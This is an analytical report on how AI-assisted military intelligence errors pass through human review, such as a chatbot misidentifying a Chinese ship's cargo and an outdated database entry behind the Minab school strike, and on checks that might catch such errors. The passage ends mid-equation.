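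The argument that reviewers have no time to check is stronger for some targets than for others. A crew under missile attack may have less than a minute, which is too little time to check a chain of documents. A merchant ship takes days to cross an ocean, and a naval base does not move. In the cases described in most detail, the enemy was not forcing a decision within seconds, so the lack of checking came mostly from the military's own schedule.

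For a human in the loop to catch an error, three things have to happen in turn:

P(caught) = P(doubts) × P(finds the error, given doubt) × P(stops the operation, given the finding)

A reviewer needs a reason to doubt the AI's output, such as knowing that a chatbot identified the cargo. To find the error, the reviewer then needs the manifest and the intercepts themselves, and enough time to read them. To stop the operation, a junior officer needs the authority to order a delay without first persuading the person who wants to go ahead.

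Suppose the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The reviewer then catches about 14% of errors. Giving more time to reviewers who already have doubts might raise the second probability to 0.9, but they would still catch only 16%. A note disclosing the chatbot's part might raise the first probability to 0.6, and the reviewer would then catch 43%. These numbers are made up, and with different ones the bottleneck could be another step. If the reviewer can't see the manifest, for example, the second probability is close to zero and the note makes almost no difference.

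## How errors build up from one step to the next

Several people review most targets and boarding plans, so a reviewer who misses many errors may do little harm if the others catch them. Whether the others catch them depends largely on the evidence each reviewer uses. No military has published error rates for these steps, so the numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Rare cargo and false flags

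Imagine a tool that screens ships' manifests for parts of a nuclear weapons program. Of 10,000 manifests, one is truly suspect. The tool flags a suspect manifest 95% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the chance that a flagged manifest (F) is really suspect (S):

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / [P(F | S) × P(S) + P(F | not S) × P(not S)]

= (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.087

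So a flag is right about 9% of the time. The 9,999 innocent manifests produce about ten flags and the suspect one produces 0.95 on average, about 11 in total. The tool in the earlier example of dual-use shipments raised false alarms 50 times as often, and about 2% of its flags were right. This tool is much better, but only 9% of its flags are right because its target cargo is ten times rarer.

The same result is easier to use as odds. Before the flag, the odds that the manifest is suspect are 1 to 9,999. The tool is 950 times as likely to flag a suspect manifest as an innocent one (0.95 / 0.001), so a flag multiplies the odds by 950, making them about 1 to 10.5.

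How often a flag is right therefore depends as much on the starting odds as on the tool. If analysts screen only ships they already have some reason to suspect, and 1 in 100 of those carries nuclear parts, a flag from the same tool is right about 91% of the time. A commander who sees a flag needs to know why analysts were checking that ship. In the case of the Chinese ship, the public accounts don't show whether Special Operations Command Pacific already suspected it or had only passed on a manifest. No one knows how often the analyst's chatbot raised false alarms.

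The earlier suspicion also has to rest on different evidence from the tool's flag. If an officer picks out a ship because its manifest mentions vacuum pumps, and the tool flags it for the same two words, the flag adds almost no new evidence.

Reported figures for Lavender, the Israeli system for finding suspected militants, show the effect of rarity. According to Fortune (2024), it scored almost everyone in Gaza and was 90% accurate. This must mean that about 90% of the 37,000 people on its list were militants. If it meant that Lavender wrongly marked 10% of ordinary people, it would have marked some 220,000 of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, about six times the number on the list. The other 10% of the list, or 3,700 people, were wrongly marked, which is a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, slightly worse than the imaginary manifest tool's. Lavender's marks were still right far more often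 than the tool's flags, because militants are much more common in Gaza than nuclear parts are on merchant ships.

### Several checks that amount to one

Three reviewers look at every target on a list, and each of them misses 30% of the errors. If their misses are independent, the share of errors that passes all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. If all three rely on the same document and it misleads them in the same way, the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed, and 30% gets through.

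If 1% of the targets on a list of 1,000 are wrong before review, the list contains ten wrong targets. Independent reviewers leave an average of 0.27 wrong targets per list, or roughly one for every four lists, while reviewers who share the same blind spot leave three per list.

Real reviewers are usually somewhere in between, since even three people who read the same page will notice different things. Say that 20% of errors leave no trace in the target's file, and that each reviewer misses one in eight of the others. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall:

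0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125 = 0.30

But the share that all three miss is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.20

Two of the ten wrong targets still pass review, and adding a fourth or even a tenth reviewer would hardly change that. Each reviewer would also miss 30% of errors in a team whose members err independently, so the only way to tell the two teams apart is to compare which errors each reviewer missed.

An error in MIDB, the main US target database, can affect both a target list and the no-strike list used to check it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes a non-public targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, under which MIDB is the national database for both target lists and no-strike lists, which record places that forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. If staff have entered a building as a naval facility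 and nobody has entered it as a school, comparing the target with the no-strike list finds no conflict. It isn't publicly known what the no-strike list contained for Minab.

Under the doctrine, everyone involved in targeting should also share standardized data and stop relying on local databases. This might have saved the children at Minab, because an analyst's 2019 remark about the site would have been more likely to reach the people choosing targets. (The New York Times reported that the analyst also told one other person.) The drawback of sharing data is that a mistake in the database reaches everyone who uses it. With separate databases, someone may notice that the entries for a building differ and ask why.

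Recent satellite imagery is a better check on an old entry because a photograph of a playground does not depend on what someone typed into MIDB years earlier. In a similar example, an Israeli soldier told the Associated Press that AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even though the owner lives elsewhere, so people have to confirm who is inside before a strike. Watching the house can reveal an error that rechecking the ownership record would miss.

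Finding truly separate evidence takes some care. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, recommends that analysts corroborate a model's identification with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. That is good advice in general, but Lavender already used phone data. If a man had taken over a militant's phone number, another phone signal would have repeated the mistake, while a neighbor could have corrected it. Asking a second chatbot carries a similar risk, because two government tools with different names may run the same commercial model.

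### How "may be" becomes "is"

A claim about cargo usually depends on several inferences. An analyst may conclude that the pumps on a manifest are likely of a type used in enrichment, that the buyer is likely a front company, that the front company likely works for a weapons program, and that this shipment is likely meant for that work. The US standard for analytic writing, Intelligence Community Directive 203, uses "likely" for probabilities between 55% and 80%. If each step has an 80% chance of being true once the earlier ones are, the chance that the whole chain holds is

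0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

If a conclusion requires four independent steps to be true, and each is 55% likely, the chance that all four are true is about 9%. The conclusion is probably false even though the analyst believes every step. A careful writer would say so, but someone who summarizes only the final step would write "likely meant for a weapons program", and whoever makes a briefing slide from that summary may drop the "likely".

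This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A person or a language model told to cut a page to a paragraph has to remove words, and a sentence is still grammatical without its "may". The next writer sees only the shorter version and has no reason to put the qualification back. Changing the format can have the same effect, as in the earlier frequency converter example.

The intelligence report on the Chinese ship is secret, so outsiders can't trace how its wording changed, but they can trace changes in the news coverage. In CNN's account, the chatbot misidentified the cargo. A few hours later, the summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributed the mistake to an analyst. This probably happened because one sentence had to cover both the analyst and the chatbot, but it changes where the error appears to have entered.

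Coverage of Minab contains a subtler case. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had approved "some strikes" despite warnings about old records, and two of them said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The opening of Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* says that commanders approved this particular target after disregarding warnings about this particular site. That inference is reasonable and may be true, but it is more specific than the sources' statements. Readers can find the original wording further down the article, but a commander who receives only the top line of an intelligence summary has no fuller text to check it against.

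RUSI's paper suggests that a model should give a numerical level of certainty for each identification instead of a yes or no. People passing on the identification are less likely to drop a number by accident than a word like "may", and a later reader can multiply the number by those from other steps. The number has to come from testing, though.

### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a single claim is repeated in several documents and so seems to come from several sources. It has caused serious errors without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that the Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed almost 100 reports based on his statements. A reader who searched the files for these laboratories would have found many documents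 that all relied on him.

In the manifest example, the chance of nuclear parts after the flag was 9%. A second source, who learned about the cargo separately, then reports them too. If such a source is 100 times more likely to report nuclear parts when they are on board than when they aren't, the odds rise to 9.5 to 1, or about 90%. If the second document only repeats the first, the chance stays at 9%. An officer who mistakes two such copies for two separate sources will put the chance at 99.9%.

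The exam list in Gaza had some of the same structure, because the case against several people rested on that one file. Anyone comparing their profiles would have seen what looked like a network of suspects connected by a document, but only because the software had misread it.

Checking translated intercepts against the Israeli military's targeting systems is useful if the two draw on different information. But because Lavender's scores are partly based on intercepted calls, a mistranslated call could raise a man's score, and that score could then seem to confirm the mistranslation. The Associated Press did not report any case of this.

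Errors can also spread through chatbots that search government files. If the false intelligence report about the Chinese ship is still in those files, an analyst who asks about the ship next year may get an answer that cites it. Because the report is an official document in the proper format, the analyst would have no obvious reason to suspect that another chatbot had supplied the claim. Nobody has reported such a case. Preventing one would require someone to withdraw the original report and every document that quotes it.

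A story can also appear to gain sources as it is retold. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes both "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to one person, whereas The Indian Express attributes the second remark to "another source". An ordinary attempt to vary a sentence gave readers of The Indian Express an extra witness to the danger of war.

An early mistake can spread further when software learns from it. Fortune reported that the data used to train Lavender included some Palestinian civil defense workers. If people label a rescue worker as a militant, the software may treat rescue workers' phone habits as suspicious and raise the scores of many others who share them. A reviewer who compares a new suspect with known militants would then be using the same bad labels.

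### What accident theories explain

Researchers who study accidents in hospitals, power plants and aviation have described many chains like these. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990) and *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), argued that organizations put several layers of defense between a hazard and the people it could harm. Every layer has weaknesses, and an accident happens when the hazard passes through every layer. Reason later drew the layers as slices of Swiss cheese.

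He also distinguished active failures from latent ones. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* defines active failures as errors or violations by frontline workers, while latent failures include poor management decisions and flawed technology. The distinction explains a good deal about the Minab strike. The databases had been unconnected for years before anyone approved it, and their replacement was already late. The military knew how to repair such a weakness. In 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there, which took more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. For Iran, analysts were still working through thousands of records in the last weeks before the war.

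The Swiss cheese model fits less well when checks share a source. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes holes that open and close at random and line up by chance, which resembles the assumption behind the 2.7% figure. If every reviewer reads the same false document, the hole is in the same place in every slice, and another reviewer who reads it adds no protection. Reason did write that latent conditions can leave long-lasting holes, so this is a weakness of the popular version of the model more than of his theory.

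*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* classes the Swiss cheese model as a chain-of-events model and warns that the choice of model shapes what an analysis finds. For example, the New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* presents outdated intelligence as the first failure and the accelerated targeting process as the second. This order is easy to follow, but it makes speed look like a separate failure, when the rush also limited how many records analysts could update and how closely anyone could review them.

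In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so small failures combine in ways operators don't foresee. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

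Perrow's theory helps explain Maven's part in the Minab case. Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems, which removed the pauses between them, and some staff apparently misunderstood which problems it would flag. But Perrow used the term "system accident" only for unexpected interactions and treated failures in a foreseeable sequence separately. It was foreseeable that an old record could lead to a strike on the wrong building, and government auditors had criticized the database in 2020. The theory fits the ship episode even less well. A false statement passed directly from one document to the next, and the process still had enough slack for officials to stop the boarding when planes were already in the air.

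Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, studied a military misidentification in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots, working under the control of a US radar plane, had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Mi-24 "Hinds", according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. Almost two years of investigations found no single culprit.

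Several checks had failed in connected ways. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters, and their crews were using the wrong code for that zone in the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. The lead pilot thought he saw Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied that he could see two helicopters, and the leader took this as agreement about the type. Because the leader had already named the type, the wingman's look was not an independent check, and the leader could not tell from the short reply whether the wingman had any doubt.

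Snook's explanation is practical drift. Over three years of patrols, each unit had adjusted the written rules to suit its daily work. These adjustments made sense locally and caused no trouble while the units rarely interacted. But each unit still expected the others to follow the original rules, and on the day they had to coordinate, those expectations were wrong.

The same mismatch could explain why commanders trusted the intelligence report about the ship. They may have assumed the analyst had examined the sources as the standard requires, while the analyst's office had come to rely on a chatbot for that work. Drift also describes well how people at Minab might become used to approving records marked as out of date. The theory fits AI tools less well because practice can drift only from an existing rule, and the offices that use these tools may never have had a common procedure for checking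 the results.

### The cases compared

The table below compares the two US cases with the two errors that an Israeli officer caught. Its main sources are Ynetnews for the ship, the Los Angeles Times for Minab and the Associated Press for the Israeli errors.

| Case | Where the error entered | What hid it | Checks that shared a source | What stopped it or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Reportedly in the chatbot's answer | A second use of AI put the claim into the standard format | Planners and commanders seem to have relied on the same intelligence report | Officials examined the report just before the boarding |
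| Minab school | People left an old military label in the database | The database's official status | Target lists and no-strike lists came from MIDB; later reviews may have relied on it too | The 2019 remark and the warnings on old records failed to stop the strike |
| Arabic word for "payment" | Machine translation from Arabic to Hebrew | A plausible sentence about a weapon | Unknown; the first reviewer may have relied on the translated text | A second officer, there by chance, noticed it |
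| Exam list | Software treated the file as incriminating | Real names in a real file | Several profiles depended on one spreadsheet | The same officer recognized a school exam list |

The strike on the car in Lebanon is not included here because the officer who discussed it could not say where the error entered the chain of decision. A second source confirmed to the Associated Press that the strike was a mistake but gave no details.

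The errors began in different places, and at Minab the AI passed along a mistake that people had made. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* found no evidence that Maven had malfunctioned. In every case, though, the military probably already had evidence against the false claim: intelligence on the ship's manifest, the analyst's remark about the school, the original phone call, or the title of the spreadsheet. Later readers mostly worked from material derived from that evidence. Where people caught the error, they did so by questioning the derived material, and in the two Israeli cases this appears to have depended on who was present.

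These cases can't show how often AI causes such errors or how often people catch them. Suppose two militaries each produce 100 false intelligence reports with AI in a year. The first writes 10,000 reports in total, and its staff catch 99 of the false ones in draft and the last one just before an operation. The second writes only 200 reports, and its staff catch one false report just before an operation but never notice the other 99. If both late catches leak, the public sees one near-miss from each military, although 1% of the first military's reports are false and 50% of the second's are.

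Errors caught late are also more likely to leak than those caught early, because more people know about them. Catching an error late involves pilots, planners and a boarding team, any of whom may later talk to a reporter, while correcting a first draft may involve only one supervisor. An undetected error may never be reported, especially if the military records the person killed as a militant. The Associated Press's sources said that even when a mistake is known, it is extremely hard to tell whether AI contributed, because staff combine it with so many other kinds of intelligence.

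The similarities between the cases may partly result from this selection. If a claim is obviously weak, someone usually rejects it early and no journalist hears about it. The errors that become news therefore tend to be hard to spot, even if most AI errors are not. The 10% error rate reported for Lavender is a different kind of evidence because it came from a random sample of the people the system had marked. Nobody has published a similar sample of intelligence reports written with AI.

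## Checks that can stop an error before an operation

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship by examining the intelligence report more closely. Somebody could have done the same before the report went out, when no aircraft were waiting. The most useful checks put that scrutiny earlier in the chain. US intelligence agencies already require some of them on paper.

### Tracing each claim to its source

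The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets common rules for analysis and sourcing. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), grew out of a law that Congress passed in 2004 after the September 11 attacks (Belfer Center, 2024). Besides its rules on uncertainty and source quality, the directive requires analysts to state the assumptions their argument depends on and to assess plausible alternatives. The alternatives matter most when an unlikely event could have a large effect, as with a nuclear shipment. An analyst following this rule would have had to list the innocent uses of the cargo.

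Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever a judgment depends on a source. The note should cite the most original source available and give enough detail for a reader to find it. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, including its age. The directive strongly encourages a short statement on the sources as a whole, including which of them really corroborate each other.

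An endnote on the claim about nuclear components would have had to name a supporting document. If the chatbot invented the link, the analyst would have found no such document. The check fails if the analyst copies the chatbot's citations without opening them, or if the original source is wrong. At Minab, for example, tracing the school's military label would have led to an official database entry. Opening five sources for a one-page report might take half an hour, far less time than preparing a boarding.

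The sourcing rules have large gaps, however. Directive 206 covers only the types of product that agencies have listed, and it is unclear whether the document about the ship was one of them. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, analysts may also distribute a product without full sourcing and reissue it with the sources up to 30 days later, long after a boarding would be over. Commanders could close this second gap by refusing to board a ship until the sources arrive.

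The directives may not have applied to the analyst, who worked for a special operations command, according to Hindustan Times. The directives bind the intelligence community, and the law defining that community names the Defense Intelligence Agency and the military services' intelligence branches but not the regional and special operations commands.

### Marking text that AI produced

Guidance on AI-produced text existed more than a year before the ship episode. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), signed in the last days of the Biden administration and later amended on technical points, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.

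Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies have not modified, even though these may be the least tested. This exemption holds only if the user follows other laws and policies, so an analyst who pasted secret intercepts into a public website could not rely on it. Another exemption covers AI that a department supplies for work other than intelligence. It would apply to using GenAI.mil for a travel form, but not to using it to assess a ship's cargo.

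If the directive applied to the analyst, the intelligence report should probably have carried a notice, but officials seem not to have seen one. The directive may not have applied, the analyst may have ignored it, or someone may have removed the notice when copying the text.

A narrower standard, ICS 206-01, covers citations of open-source and commercial material. It dates from 2017, and Federal News Network reported that the version ODNI signed in December 2024 includes rules for citing generative AI. According to Pangea Research, analysts have to treat an AI tool as a source and give readers enough detail to judge its contribution. The wording of the question and the version of the model matter because changing either can change the answer. In the ship case, this standard would have helped with the open-source material but not with the secret intercepts.

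The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) already marks its machine-made products. In Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, NGA director Frank Whitworth described a template that goes around each product with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). A matrix on the template shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or did both. Software fills in these details, so the marking takes analysts almost no time.

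The intelligence report about the ship would have been harder to label because a person and a chatbot both worked on it. If analysts must mark every document in which AI corrected punctuation, nearly all documents will soon carry the mark and readers will stop noticing it. A more useful note would separate editing from analysis, for instance "AI identified the cargo; no engineer has reviewed this". Even such a note only gives readers a reason to doubt. It would not have protected the school in Minab, where people had created the false label.

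### Linking databases and dating their entries

Connecting the analyst's tool to the main target database would have given the 2019 remark about the school a much better chance of reaching Centcom. But a linked system also spreads mistakes as efficiently as corrections, and this remedy is the slowest because the replacement for that database is already years late.

Dating the entries is quicker, but it helps only if an old date triggers some action. The databases already marked old records before the war, and commanders reportedly approved some of them anyway. A firmer rule would keep a fixed site off the strike list until an analyst had confirmed its current use from recent evidence. Software could enforce this by blocking the entry's export unless a named senior officer overrode the block in writing.

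The choice of date matters too. An entry can have separate dates for its last edit, the last check of its coordinates and the last confirmation of the building's use. Staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its entry. If each review updated a single "last reviewed" date, the entry would have looked current while the information about the building's use got older. Only the date when someone last confirmed the use would have shown that this information was old.

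These checks would not have helped with the false claim about the Chinese ship, because that claim was new. For fixed sites, they mainly require analysts' time before a war, and the earlier estimate for Minab suggests that this is manageable.

### Making target vetting compulsory

US doctrine lets commanders decide whether to request target vetting. Making vetting compulsory would prevent a commander in a hurry from skipping it. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

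It is still unclear whether Centcom asked for vetting, so it is uncertain whether a rule making vetting compulsory would have saved the school. If Centcom did ask, analysts missed the error, and the fault lay in how they did the vetting. A vetting team would need to answer a specific question, such as what people use the building for today and which evidence from the past few months shows it.

Analysts can begin vetting a naval base months before a war and repeat a shorter version in the final days. A missile launcher may move before they finish vetting it. A workable vetting rule would therefore exempt moving targets and self-defense, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to apply the exemption too broadly. The rule would also have to mention boardings explicitly. Vetting in US doctrine concerns targets for attack, so a rule written only for strikes would probably not have covered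 the ship.

### A second look without the first conclusion

A supervisor can check an analyst's report on a ship's cargo by giving a second analyst the manifest and the intercepts, without the report, and asking what the cargo is. Withholding the report matters because an analyst who has already read "nuclear components" will tend to look for them. If the second analyst answers "industrial pumps, buyer unclear", the two have to explain their disagreement before anyone plans a boarding.

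Blind review of this kind would catch invented links and dropped qualifications, and it should work well against misread words if the second analyst listens to the original recording. It would miss a false statement in the source material, because both analysts would read it. The second analyst should work without the chatbot the first one used.

The request itself can reveal the answer, because someone who receives the papers of a single Chinese ship in the middle of a war with Iran will guess why. Mixing them with the papers of four ordinary ships would help, but it would mean more reading.

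Blind review of every intelligence report would roughly double the analysts' work, but few reports lead to the use of force. If a command received 200 reports a month and planned operations based on five, reviewing only those five at three hours each would take 15 hours a month.

### Stricter evidence when the target belongs to a nuclear-armed state

A wrongful boarding costs more when the ship's home country can answer with nuclear weapons in reserve, so commanders should want stronger evidence first. Let p be the probability that the suspect cargo is on board, B the benefit of seizing it and C the cost of boarding an innocent ship. Boarding is worthwhile when

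p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 4. If an innocent ship belongs to a small country that will accept an apology, C might be 1, and a 20% chance of finding the cargo is enough to justify boarding. If the ship is Chinese and boarding it might start a fight with the Chinese navy, C might be 16, and the threshold rises to 80%. The imaginary screening tool's flags were right 9% of the time, so a flag would not justify boarding in either case.

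Nobody can measure these consequences precisely, so a practical rule would probably specify the kind of evidence required. It could require that a senior officer has seen the original manifest and that at least one source has independently reached the same conclusion. The extra work might take several hours or a day, which is tolerable when a ship is still days from port. The rule would not stop every error, since US officials had several sources in the Yinhe affair and all of them were wrong.

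A stricter standard would also give smugglers a reason to use Chinese ships. This drawback is real but smaller than it seems, because a navy could still follow a suspect ship, question its master by radio or ask for an inspection in port, as eventually happened with the Yinhe. The rule would also have to define a Chinese ship, since Beijing might react strongly to the seizure of a vessel that has a Chinese owner and crew but flies the flag of Panama.

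### Who would carry out the checks

These checks all require staff, and the Pentagon has struggled to staff its existing plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on October 14, 2026 that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. Officials told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete as of April.

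The division also runs a council where different parts of the department discuss common problems. The council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and four components of the department said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had in that period. Such a council could, for example, resolve differences in how offices read the same guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

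The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department. The projects include tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the results:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
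| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 |

The first result is partly good news, since a team has to look for risks to identify them. The third is more worrying because errors like those in the ship episode appear only once people use a tool for real work. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

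The department agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a formal charter, but it had done neither by October 22. Even a fully staffed division would not review each intelligence report. Its work affects errors indirectly, through tool testing and user training.

### Using more AI to find errors

Some targeting experts think more AI is the way to prevent errors like the one at Minab. According to The Decoder, they told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Albergotti, who had argued in Semafor that AI could have caught the Minab error, compared the debate with the one over self-driving cars, where a single terrible accident can sway the public more than a better overall record.

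Screening targets with software could save analysts a lot of time. Suppose a thorough check takes three hours per target, or 3,000 hours for 1,000 targets. If software compares all of them with public maps overnight and flags 100, analysts can check those in 300 hours, or six hours for each of 50 people. A broad search would have had a good chance of flagging the school in Minab, which was easy to find online.

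The search would miss a clinic that is not on any map. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school, which is a good reason to have a person examine each flag rather than let the software remove the target.

After the Minab strike, Maven gained a function that re-reviews targets and flags inconsistent intelligence, the Los Angeles Times reported. The function can find conflicts only within the information it receives. If Maven held the old military label while the analyst's remark stayed in an unconnected tool, the function would have had nothing to compare and would not have flagged the target. Staff might then have trusted the target more than before. A language model asked to review the report on the ship would have had the same problem if it received only the finished text. Given the manifest and the intercepts as well, it could have looked for the missing link.

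The military can test such a function by planting known errors in a practice list. If staff relabel 50 schools and clinics as military buildings and the software flags 45, commanders have some evidence of how well it catches such errors. The test should include cases in which the contrary evidence is in another database, because Minab gives reason to worry about those cases.

### Confidential reporting of near-misses

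A command that catches an error can fix its own procedures, but other commands using the same chatbot may never hear about it. Civil aviation had this problem in 1974, when a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks after the near-miss, a TWA airliner hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

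The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send a report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read it and may call the writer for more information. They then remove names and other identifying details, return the identification slip to the writer, and put the anonymous version in a public database. If the danger is urgent, they send an alert.

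The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish the people who file them. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often an error happens, but a few good descriptions can reveal a confusing chart.

US intelligence agencies have some channels for reporting problems. Directive 505 requires them to have procedures for reporting misuse of AI, including anonymous complaints where appropriate. Directive 203 provides for an ombuds, an independent official to whom analysts can bring concerns in confidence, though analysts outside ODNI normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. Both deal mainly with complaints, but an analyst who nearly sent out a false claim needs a way to report how it happened.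 In a separate report on AI purchasing, the GAO recommended that the Pentagon systematically collect lessons learned, and the department agreed, but those lessons are unlikely to cover errors such as a misread manifest.

A military system for reporting near-misses would need a host outside the analyst's chain of command, with staff cleared to read secret material. It would need to protect people from discipline for the honest mistakes they report, but not for recklessness or for concealing a strike that killed civilians. Each report should include the question put to the chatbot, its answer and the source that exposed the error. This material might already exist, because Directive 206 requires agencies to keep a record of ephemeral sources, such as chat transcripts, for at least a year when a covered product cites them.

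Keeping reports anonymous would be harder than in aviation, because only a few people worked on the Chinese ship case and any colleague would recognize the story. The host could publish just the pattern, for example that a chatbot had treated a dual-use product as proof of a weapons program, and send it to every office with the same tool. The analyst would file the report after the event, which might take half an hour and would not delay an operation.

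### The US-China incident channel

If every check fails, a call between governments might still keep a mistaken boarding from turning into a fight. AI was due to be on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, and some Chinese officials had privately discussed forms of arms control for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After the summit, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

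The channel would cover a case like the ship only if the two governments' definition of an AI incident included it. Most definitions would include a system that breaks out of its operators' control, but they might not include a wrong sentence in an intelligence report, particularly if a person signed off on it.

Timing is a bigger problem. While the boarding party prepared, commanders believed they had ordinary intelligence about a nuclear shipment, so they had no AI incident to report. Once officials found the error, they called off the boarding, and Washington had little reason to tell Beijing about it. The channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because US officials could then have explained how the mistake happened and perhaps shown enough of the evidence to make an accident believable.

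Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that he wanted mechanisms to keep technical failures from growing into security crises. He argued that China and the United States could cooperate without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. His comments appeared in Feng's (2026) article on the ship episode, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*.

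The United States could also have asked China about the cargo before sending anyone. It would not have needed a special AI channel, because the two militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. But China declined a call when the US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Asking also gives a guilty crew time to throw the cargo overboard, and the United States may not believe a denial, as happened with the Yinhe in 1993.

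## What can be known when officials do not confirm a report

China answered the accusation about the Yinhe. But Hindustan Times reported that neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific replied when CNN asked about the ship episode in September 2026. Central Command also did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times.

An unnamed defense official told The Daily Beast that "as a matter of policy" the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning". The official added that the department was committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

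These are all non-confirmations, meaning responses or silences that neither affirm nor deny a report. An official could use the word "alleged" about a plan that existed, even though the word sounds skeptical. The sentence on verification describes a general aim, and an official could have written it whether the checks on the ship report worked well, badly or not at all.

### Silence, refusal, investigation and denial

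Silence is the hardest response to interpret. The press office may have missed the deadline, or its staff may not have been cleared to know about the ship. A refusal to comment on policy grounds shows that someone read the question and chose an answer, but the official would presumably have said the same thing if the story were invented.

When officials say an event is "under investigation", they usually concede that something happened but leave open what caused it and who was at fault, sometimes for a long time. They have used the phrase about Minab, where nobody could plausibly deny that the school had been destroyed.

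Later evidence can contradict a denial, but how easily depends on the wording. If a named official said that no US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026, anyone on the boarding team would know whether that was true. If the official said only that CNN's story was inaccurate, one wrong detail in the story would be enough to justify the statement.

The Pentagon sometimes denies reports outright. In March 2025, The New York Times reported that Elon Musk was about to be briefed on secret plans for a possible war with China. The department's chief spokesman called the story "completely fake" and said the newspaper should retract it, according to Hindustan Times' *Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell slams ‘garbage’ NYT report*. Hegseth and President Trump denied it too.

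The administration has openly contradicted CNN. The White House disputes individual news stories on a web page, and a copy from June 2026 includes CNN's coverage of the Iran war. No published account of the ship episode quotes an official denying it, which raises the question of whether the lack of a denial is itself evidence.

### How much silence shows

It depends on how often officials deny false stories compared with true ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that a story is true (T), and that officials deny 40% of false stories and 10% of true ones. They therefore leave 60% of false stories and 90% of true ones undenied. If no denial comes (N), Bayes' rule gives

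P(T | N) = P(N | T) × P(T) / [P(N | T) × P(T) + P(N | not T) × P(not T)]

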